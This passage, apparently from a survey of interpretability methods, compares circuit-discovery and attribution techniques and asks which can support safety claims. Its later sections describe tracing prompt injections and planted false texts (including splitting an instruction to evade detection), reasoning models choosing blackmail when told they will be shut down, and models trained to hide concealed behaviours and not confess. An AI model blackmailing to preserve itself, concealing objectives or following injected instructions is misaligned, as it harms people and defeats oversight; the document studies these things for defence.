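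Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, aiming for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that recovered at least 85 per cent of the performance. On verb agreement, the circuits found by edge attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first feed-forward network, an edge the task requires. On a task that involved choosing between two names, activation patching did best, with a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.

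Earlier studies often judged a method by how many components its circuits shared with a circuit found by hand. The agreement result shows that this can mislead, because a circuit could contain 999 of the 1,000 correct edges and still fail completely if the missing one is the edge from the input.

Overlap between the circuits for different tasks has the same weakness. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") with the one for naming a category ("diamonds, and other"). Of the nodes in either circuit, 58 per cent were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86, mostly because circuits with almost no overlap fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. When overlap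 is moderate, researchers have to run one task's circuit on the other task to find out whether it works there.

### Where attribution and circuits meet

Token attribution and circuit analysis overlap. Value zeroing intervenes on connections, because it removes what one token passes to another in a layer. Unlike activation patching, it measures the change in a token's vector rather than in the model's output, and it replaces the value vector with zeros rather than with the vector from an altered sentence. Replacing the value vector of "keys" with that of "key" and measuring M would be activation patching.

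Ferrando and Voita (2024) build a graph from context-mixing scores in *Information Flow Routes*. They start at the vector that produces the prediction and work down through the layers. At each step, they score each contribution with ALTI's measure of how close it is to the sum it belongs to. They keep the edges that score above a threshold and continue from the nodes those edges lead to. In the one-layer example used earlier for value zeroing, ALTI gave token 1 a score of 0.21, token 2 0.18 and the target's old vector 0.61, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove the edge from token 2.

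Ferrando and Voita's method takes one forward pass and doesn't need an altered sentence. For 50 examples of the task with two names, it took 5 seconds, while ACDC, an automated form of activation patching, took 8 minutes. The routes it found largely contained the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with heads active in almost any sentence. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the scores for a contrasting sentence. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches, also describes the routes as larger and more generic than patching circuits.

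However, subtraction can remove too much. A head that copies the subject's number may contribute equally after "The key" and "The keys", so its scores would cancel even though the number it copies determines the verb form. Patching would find this head because it replaces the content the head copies.

Contextual decomposition, which the Amsterdam group had used to study an LSTM, can also be adapted to find circuits. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, start with an attention head instead of a word. They split the head's output into its average over many texts, γ, and its deviation from that average, β, and follow both parts through the network. The head's relevance to a later component is the size of β there divided by the size of γ. They find the heads most relevant to the output, then the heads most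 relevant to those, and remove any that the circuit doesn't need.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on choosing between names, completing a range of years and completing the documentation of a Python function. On average across the tasks, a head from the circuit found by hand had a 97 per cent chance of ranking above a head outside it. The search took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours. On all three tasks, the circuits also reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than those from edge attribution patching, but circuits of the same size found by hand did better still. They did not compare their method with EAP-IG.

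Hsu and colleagues say that their decomposition uses no approximations, but it applies softmax to β alone. The same step was one reason to doubt the scores for the SHA-RNN. It matters less here because they check the resulting circuit by removing everything else. A bigger limitation is that their circuits contain only attention heads, whereas the indispensable edge for verb agreement in GPT-2 led to a feed-forward network.

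### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

An attention head or feed-forward network can do several jobs at once, so Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) looks for smaller units. It replaces a model's feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. The method then produces an attribution graph for one prompt, which shows how the active features contribute to one another and to the output. The first study applied it to an 18-layer model, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a version for popular open models.

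To make these contributions add up, the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. According to the reading notes in *Paper of the Day*, every interaction between features then becomes linear. In the agreement example, a graph could show a plural feature moving from "keys" to the last position through a particular head. It would not show why that head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet", which we need to know to predict whether an attractor will cause an agreement error.

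Neither value zeroing nor a graph with frozen attention explains why the model attends where it does. This omission matters for both methods because attention determines which information moves between tokens.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to partly explain why a head attends to a given token. Before softmax, an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. Suppose a query has one feature that matches subjects and another that matches nearby nouns. The score for "keys" might be 4, with 3 from the first feature and 1 from the second, and the score for "cabinet" might be 2, all from the second. The head would then attend mostly to "keys" because "keys" is the subject.

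Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. The attention score is high when matching features in the query and key align within one of these parts. They still wrote in February 2026 that the field lacked tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, so their method provides only part of that explanation.

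The transcoder also only imitates the networks it replaces, so a step in the graph may not exist in the original model. To check, researchers have to change the corresponding feature in the original model and see whether the output responds as predicted. Anthropic says that the graphs partially reveal a model's steps. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the original paper, only about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight. That may be enough for exploratory research, but it is a serious limitation for the safety audits discussed in the next section.

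### Results on larger models

Most early circuits came from GPT-2 small. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between two names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

The circuit-model distance is calculated from the faithfulness of circuits that contain between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the edges. It is the area between the resulting curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. A circuit that outperforms the full model also increases the distance, because it has left out edges that lowered the model's performance. The table gives the distances for Llama-3.1 8B.

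| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with average activations | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
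| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average across all models and both of their measures. On Llama, though, plain EAP does at least as well on every task except arithmetic. Integrated gradients help much more on the names task with Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where they reduce the distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

Information flow routes did worse than random edges on two of the five tasks. This is partly because the test measures whether a circuit preserves the contrast between two inputs, while the routes are meant to include everything that contributed to a prediction. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On this model, the routes scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG. Exact activation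 patching scored 0.28, possibly because it is so slow that they used fewer examples.

The benchmark is still open to new methods. In a 2025 shared task, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested RelP, which replaces the gradients in these methods with a form of relevance propagation.

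*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores tokens and components with the same backward pass. The method starts with the direction in vector space that raises the predicted word's score and carries it back through a simplified, linear version of the network. This gives a target vector at each point, and a token or component's score is the dot product of its vector with that target. If a head's output is (2, 1) and the target there is (0.5, −0.2), the head scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. Unlike an attribution graph, the method also gives credit to queries and keys.

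On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured the correct word's probability with the highest-scoring parts set to zero, and again with only those parts kept. The totals below are the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of parts. Higher totals are better, and a total can exceed 100 because the kept parts alone may give the correct word a higher probability than the full model does.

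| Method | Tokens, facts | Tokens, film reviews | Components, facts | Components, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.49 | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 7.14 | – | – |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 11.53 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 11.12 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | −4.27 | −0.51 | 34.40 | 29.13 |
| Attribution patching | – | – | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Size of each head's activation | – | – | 92.77 | 92.92 |
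| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 30.17 | 123.50 | 86.87 |

Jantsch and colleagues report that their method was the most faithful for components on both tasks, but on the names task it came second to ranking heads by activation size. That ranking does not depend on which word the model predicted, so its success suggests that this is a weak test of whether a method finds a task's circuit. For tokens, layer-wise target propagation did best on both datasets, and attention rollout did worse than random on the facts dataset.

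A comparison with exact activation patching is more convincing. On 200 examples of the names task, the scores from layer-wise target propagation and activation patching for the model's 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. For question answering with long passages, layer-wise target propagation took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

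Jantsch and colleagues also varied how they split credit between the content that the model moves and the queries, keys and gates that control the movement. Token scores were best with 50 to 70 per cent of the credit on content, while component scores were best with about 20 per cent. This fits the objection to frozen attention, since a method that ignores control may still find the right words but is more likely to miss the components that select them.

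### How much depends on the researcher's choices?

A circuit found by patching depends on the contrasting prompt used to find it. Ferrando and Voita illustrate this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had used the same prompt with 1701 as the contrast. In Ferrando and Voita's scores, the heads that handle the comparison were about as important with 1701 as with 1741, and were less important only with 1700. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that a person chose.

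Their example is weaker evidence against patching than it seems. A head can be equally important after both years and still pass on different information about them, which patching would detect. But the general point is right. Mueller and colleagues note that if the altered sentence contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one. As with contrastive attribution, the explanation depends on the contrast chosen, so a circuit that explains why the model preferred "are" to "is" need not explain why it predicted a verb at all.

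The measure of success also defines the task. M works well for agreement because there are two clear alternatives, but many behaviours have no obvious pair. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. The paper states its measure explicitly and checks that it tracks the behaviour before searching for a circuit. This allows others to challenge the choice of measure, which is still not neutral.

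Circuit results, like token attributions, also depend on what replaces the removed activations. Using zeros can make a circuit fail even when it includes everything important. Hsu and colleagues found that average activations gave more faithful circuits than zeros on two of their three tasks. In the benchmark, activations from an altered sentence did better than averages, but Mueller and colleagues point out that the final test also used altered sentences. The benchmark fixes these sentences to make comparisons between methods fair, but they may not be the best ones for understanding a model.

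Even with these choices settled, a circuit shows where the relevant computation happens but not necessarily what information it uses. Mueller and colleagues test that separately. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, replacing only its internal "carry" value with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. They searched for this carry value in Llama with a method that learns directions in the model's vectors. The model gave the predicted answer in 54 per cent of cases on average across layers, and in 65 per cent in the best layer. So carrying a one is at best a partial description of how Llama adds.

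The hardest objection to answer is that a faithful circuit may be incomplete. Suppose two heads both copy the plural from "keys" and either alone is enough. Patching just one has no effect, so both score zero. Blank-out likewise gives zero to "great" and "superb" when either word is enough. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) examined GPT-2's much-studied circuit for choosing between names and found details of redundant paths that earlier studies had not shown.

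Components that work against the right answer are also easy to miss. The same GPT-2 circuit contains heads that lower the correct name's score. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks such suppression because it explains one word's score without comparing it with the scores of competing words. Hanna and colleagues try to keep these components by selecting edges with large effects in either direction. One could test whether a circuit is complete by disabling random parts of both the circuit and the full model and checking that they still behave alike. Hanna and colleagues consider this computationally demanding and say it is unclear how to choose which parts to disable.

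## Which kind of explanation can support a claim about a model's safety?

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour on one task may leave out components that matter only on other inputs. This is a serious problem when someone uses an explanation to argue that a model is safe, because a safety claim may cover everything the model might do rather than a single output. The table lists four claims and the most direct test of each.

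| Claim | What it covers | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not use the person's gender | one decision, or all decisions of that kind | change every sign of gender and repeat the decision |
| The answer came from the cited document | one answer | remove or edit the document |
| A hidden instruction caused the action | one action | remove the instruction |
| The model has no concealed objective | all possible inputs | none |

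Token attribution suits claims about a single output. It scores only the tokens in the text it analyses, so it cannot show what an absent word would have done. If a model sabotages code only when the prompt mentions a certain company, attributions for a thousand prompts that don't mention the company will not reveal this behaviour.

### The model did not use the person's gender

An attribution method can score the words in a job application that reveal the applicant's gender, but a low score is weak evidence that the model ignores gender. If the first name and email address both reveal it, removing only one may not change the decision. A better test is to replace all the cues and run the model again, which requires no access to its internals.

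*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model read a résumé for an IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. Only the candidate's name changed, to suggest a Black or White woman or man. The researchers chose eight prompts on which the model's answers varied and collected 500 responses for each version. They restarted the model at each sentence of its reasoning to see how that sentence changed the chance of an interview. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely.

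Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity when they reason about such decisions. Yet sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men (a correlation of 0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. That figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence than the restarts. The two groups differed in both gender and ethnicity, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect was due to gender.

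These results show how token attribution can miss an indirect influence. Suppose a name leads the model to write "overqualified", and this word then leads it to answer "no". If we attribute the "no" to the prompt and the written reasoning together, "overqualified" may get a high score and the name a score near zero. To find the name's influence, we would also have to attribute "overqualified" and every other step that the name might have affected.

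There may be many such steps. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its beginning into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint's influence was not contained in any single sentence.

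A developer might instead look for the components that produce gender bias and change them. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues in Amsterdam tried this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023). They gave the model sentences such as "The nurse said that", which it tends to continue with "she", and replaced the output of an attention head with its output for "The man said that". If this raises the ratio of p(he) to p(she) from 0.2 to 0.3, the head's effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5.

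They compared this form of activation patching with an automated circuit search and with their own method, DiffMask+, which learns a set of heads to replace together. Five of the top ten heads were the same for all three methods. They then trained only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the percentage improvement over the original model, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes in the bias measures. The first column shows the change in how well the model predicts ordinary text. CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias are separate bias tests, and the professions sentences are the ones used to find the heads.

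| Part trained | Predicting text | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6* | 2.3 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2* | 3.2* |
| Heads found by patching | −16.6 | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* |
| Heads found by DiffMask+ | −17.5 | 4.8* | 0.9 | 2.9* |

Training the selected heads reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, while training random heads did not, so the search had found relevant heads. But training the selected heads made little difference on WinoBias. These heads were mostly in the last layers, whereas an earlier study using other sentences had found heads in the middle of the same model. Chintam and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset influences which components these methods find. A developer who repaired the heads found using "The nurse said that" would therefore have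 little basis for saying that the model no longer uses gender.

### The answer came from the cited document

MIRAGE showed that a citation can be useful to a reader even if the model never used the document. To support the claim that the answer came from the document, we need evidence that the model used it.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain why simple removal and its opposite, showing the model one text at a time, both fail. Removal gives low scores to texts that repeat each other, as we saw earlier. Showing texts one at a time misses those that only have an effect together. If one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone leads the model to write that Alice is taller than Charlie.

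Shapley values handle both cases but need many runs of the model. TracLLM needs fewer because it searches in groups. To find the five most important of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the best five and splits those in half. It repeats this until each group contains a single text, which takes five or six rounds. TracLLM also averages only the largest increases a text produces, for instance the top 20 per cent, because the text about Alice and Bob adds much more when the text about Bob and Charlie is already present.

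In one test, TracLLM found 89 per cent of the false texts that attackers had planted among the documents a system retrieved to answer factual questions. It also found the joke Reddit comment that had led Google's search summaries to suggest putting glue in pizza sauce.

Planted falsehoods make good tests because the researchers know which texts should score high. They are also easier to trace than most citations, because a model is unlikely to have learned a false answer in training. When a model has learned the answer in training, TracLLM still returns the five highest-scoring texts, even if the model used none of them. A claim that the model used a text therefore needs a further test, such as editing the fact in the document, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

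### A hidden instruction caused the action

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document that a language model will read. A newspaper investigation found that researchers from 14 universities had done this in their own papers, using white or tiny text to ask AI reviewers for a positive review. When a model produces a suspicious output, an investigator wants to know which passage caused it.

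*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces such outputs with attention weights. Simply averaging the weights over all the tokens in a passage has two weaknesses. Much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, so the average dilutes the score. Attention also spreads out when several passages contain the same instruction. For example, if one planted token has a score of 2 before softmax and eight other tokens have 0, the planted token receives a weight of 0.48. If five of the nine tokens are planted, each with a score of 2, each receives only 0.18.

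AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five most-attended tokens in each passage. It repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each with 40 per cent of the passages, so that attention is split among fewer copies of the instruction.

For the first two columns of the table, the researchers hid an instruction five times in contexts of about 11,000 words. For the last two, they planted five false texts among the documents retrieved for each question. Precision is the share of the five highest-scoring passages that were planted. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

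| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: seconds | False texts: precision | False texts: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| The model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Removing one passage | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Showing one passage | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
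| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Attention does much better than the gradient here, although critics of raw attention would predict the opposite. But the test suits attention because each planted passage contained the whole instruction. For the same reason, showing the model one passage at a time did as well as TracLLM on hidden instructions and took about a hundredth of the time.

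The researchers then removed the five passages that AttnTrace had ranked highest, which provided the best causal evidence. With three copies of the instruction in the context, the removal lowered the attack's success rate from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. GPT-5's weights are not public, so they calculated the scores for it with Llama. Removing the passages lowered the success rate on GPT-5 from 60 per cent to zero. The attention scores describe how Llama processes the text, so the evidence about GPT-5 comes from the removal.

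AttnTrace also found malicious entries in the memory of a medical agent, and removing them stopped the attack. This test is closer to the claim about an action than the question-answering tests are. Attackers who tried to craft a hidden instruction that attracted little attention failed to evade AttnTrace. Splitting the instruction into four parts was more successful, and AttnTrace's top five passages then included 77 to 87 per cent of the parts, depending on the dataset.

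### A first check or a false assurance?

Attribution can be useful as a first check because it saves work. AttnTrace takes 22 seconds to narrow 11,000 words down to five passages of about 100 words, and an investigator can then remove those passages and run the model again. Attribution can also help other tools. In one test, DataSentinel, a detector of hidden instructions, raised a false alarm on every harmless long context. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6 per cent, but it now missed up to 21 per cent of attacks, depending on their type.

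Treating the scores as the result of the investigation is risky. In the test with hidden instructions, anyone who trusted the gradient would have blamed harmless passages and left nearly all the planted ones in place. Low scores are riskier because nobody has a reason to look further. In the Turkish pronoun study by Sarti and colleagues, a team that used only integrated gradients would have missed the link with gender stereotypes.

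Learned methods can be unreliable on kinds of examples that their training left out. Kang and colleagues trained vStream, their fast method for images, only on examples that the model had answered correctly. Safety investigators mostly want to explain failures, so they would first need to check vStream's scores against removals on failed examples.

Both positions are reasonable. The first applies when someone follows up a high score with an intervention, and the second when someone offers a low score as proof that an input had no influence.

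### Which reasoning steps matter?

Models that reason in writing give investigators another kind of evidence, but a stated reason may have had little to do with the decision. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance by having the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence. They keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, and compare the final answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays:

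importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

In an invented example, a model chooses blackmail 80 per cent of the time with the original sentence and 50 per cent of the time with a different one. The original sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

They applied this to 20 solutions of 10 difficult maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered most, while calculations mattered less because earlier sentences had often made them inevitable. Two measures that need less computation agreed only weakly with these results. Scores from the attention heads that focus on particular sentences had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences. For blocking all attention to a sentence, the correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences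 close together.

Macar and colleagues extended the method to a test in which a model reads that a company will shut it down and that an executive is having an affair. They studied 20 responses that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Because a model often repeats an idea after someone removes it, they resampled until the idea no longer appeared in the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, and eliminating them had an effect of only 0.001 to 0.003, smaller than the effect of eliminating sentences that planned the blackmail. If there were only two possible outcomes, an effect of 0.002 would be like changing the rate of blackmail from 53 to 50 per cent.

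Self-preservation may still have played a part. Removing "My survival takes precedence" from the reasoning does not remove whatever led the model to write it, and the prompt still mentions the shutdown. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding and say that the model's internal representations may differ from its text. The experiment does show that an investigator should not treat such a sentence as the cause of the blackmail just because the model wrote it.

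### The model has no concealed objective

Researchers need models with known concealed behaviours to test methods for finding them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to confess to the behaviour.

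An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a second model | 58.0 |
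| Writing the user's next message, with many such prompts | 53.2 |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with many such prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Steering the model's internal vectors towards honesty | 22.3 |

The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Some tools revealed useful evidence that the agent failed to use or could not separate from noise. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test token attribution or circuits, so their results are not direct evidence about either.

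Even with the best tool, 42 per cent of the audits missed a behaviour that was known to be present. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit with a 58 per cent chance of detecting it finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the 10 per cent falls only to about 4.5 per cent. The agent also makes ten guesses about any model, and in a real audit, unlike in the benchmark, nobody could tell which one was right.

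Circuit analysis could in principle do better, because it describes a mechanism that also applies to texts nobody has tried. If we understood all of a model's components, we could work out whether any of them served a concealed objective. In practice, researchers choose a circuit's components by their effect on a particular set of inputs. A component that acts only when a rare trigger appears has no effect on ordinary sentences, so researchers would leave it out. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's ordinary behaviour perfectly and still omit the part an auditor is looking for.

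### What developers and outsiders can check

Developers can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but a name or a hint can influence that reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues warn that a monitor looking for deception may struggle to find a single lie, because the hidden information slightly skews all of the reasoning. Auditing a model by prompting it also has limits. In AuditBench, the most successful tool found the hidden behaviour in more than 80 per cent of audits of models that had learned it from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned it from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess.

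Outsiders have fewer options because gradients, attention weights, internal features and circuits all require access to the model's weights or activations, which the public has only for open models. To study a closed model, investigators can calculate attributions with an open one and test the suspicious passages on the closed one, as in the GPT-5 experiment. This works for claims about a particular input, because removing a passage requires only an ordinary text interface. It doesn't help with a concealed objective, since the open model may not share it. Even the most successful tool in AuditBench requires the model to continue raw text without the usual chat format, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't allow.
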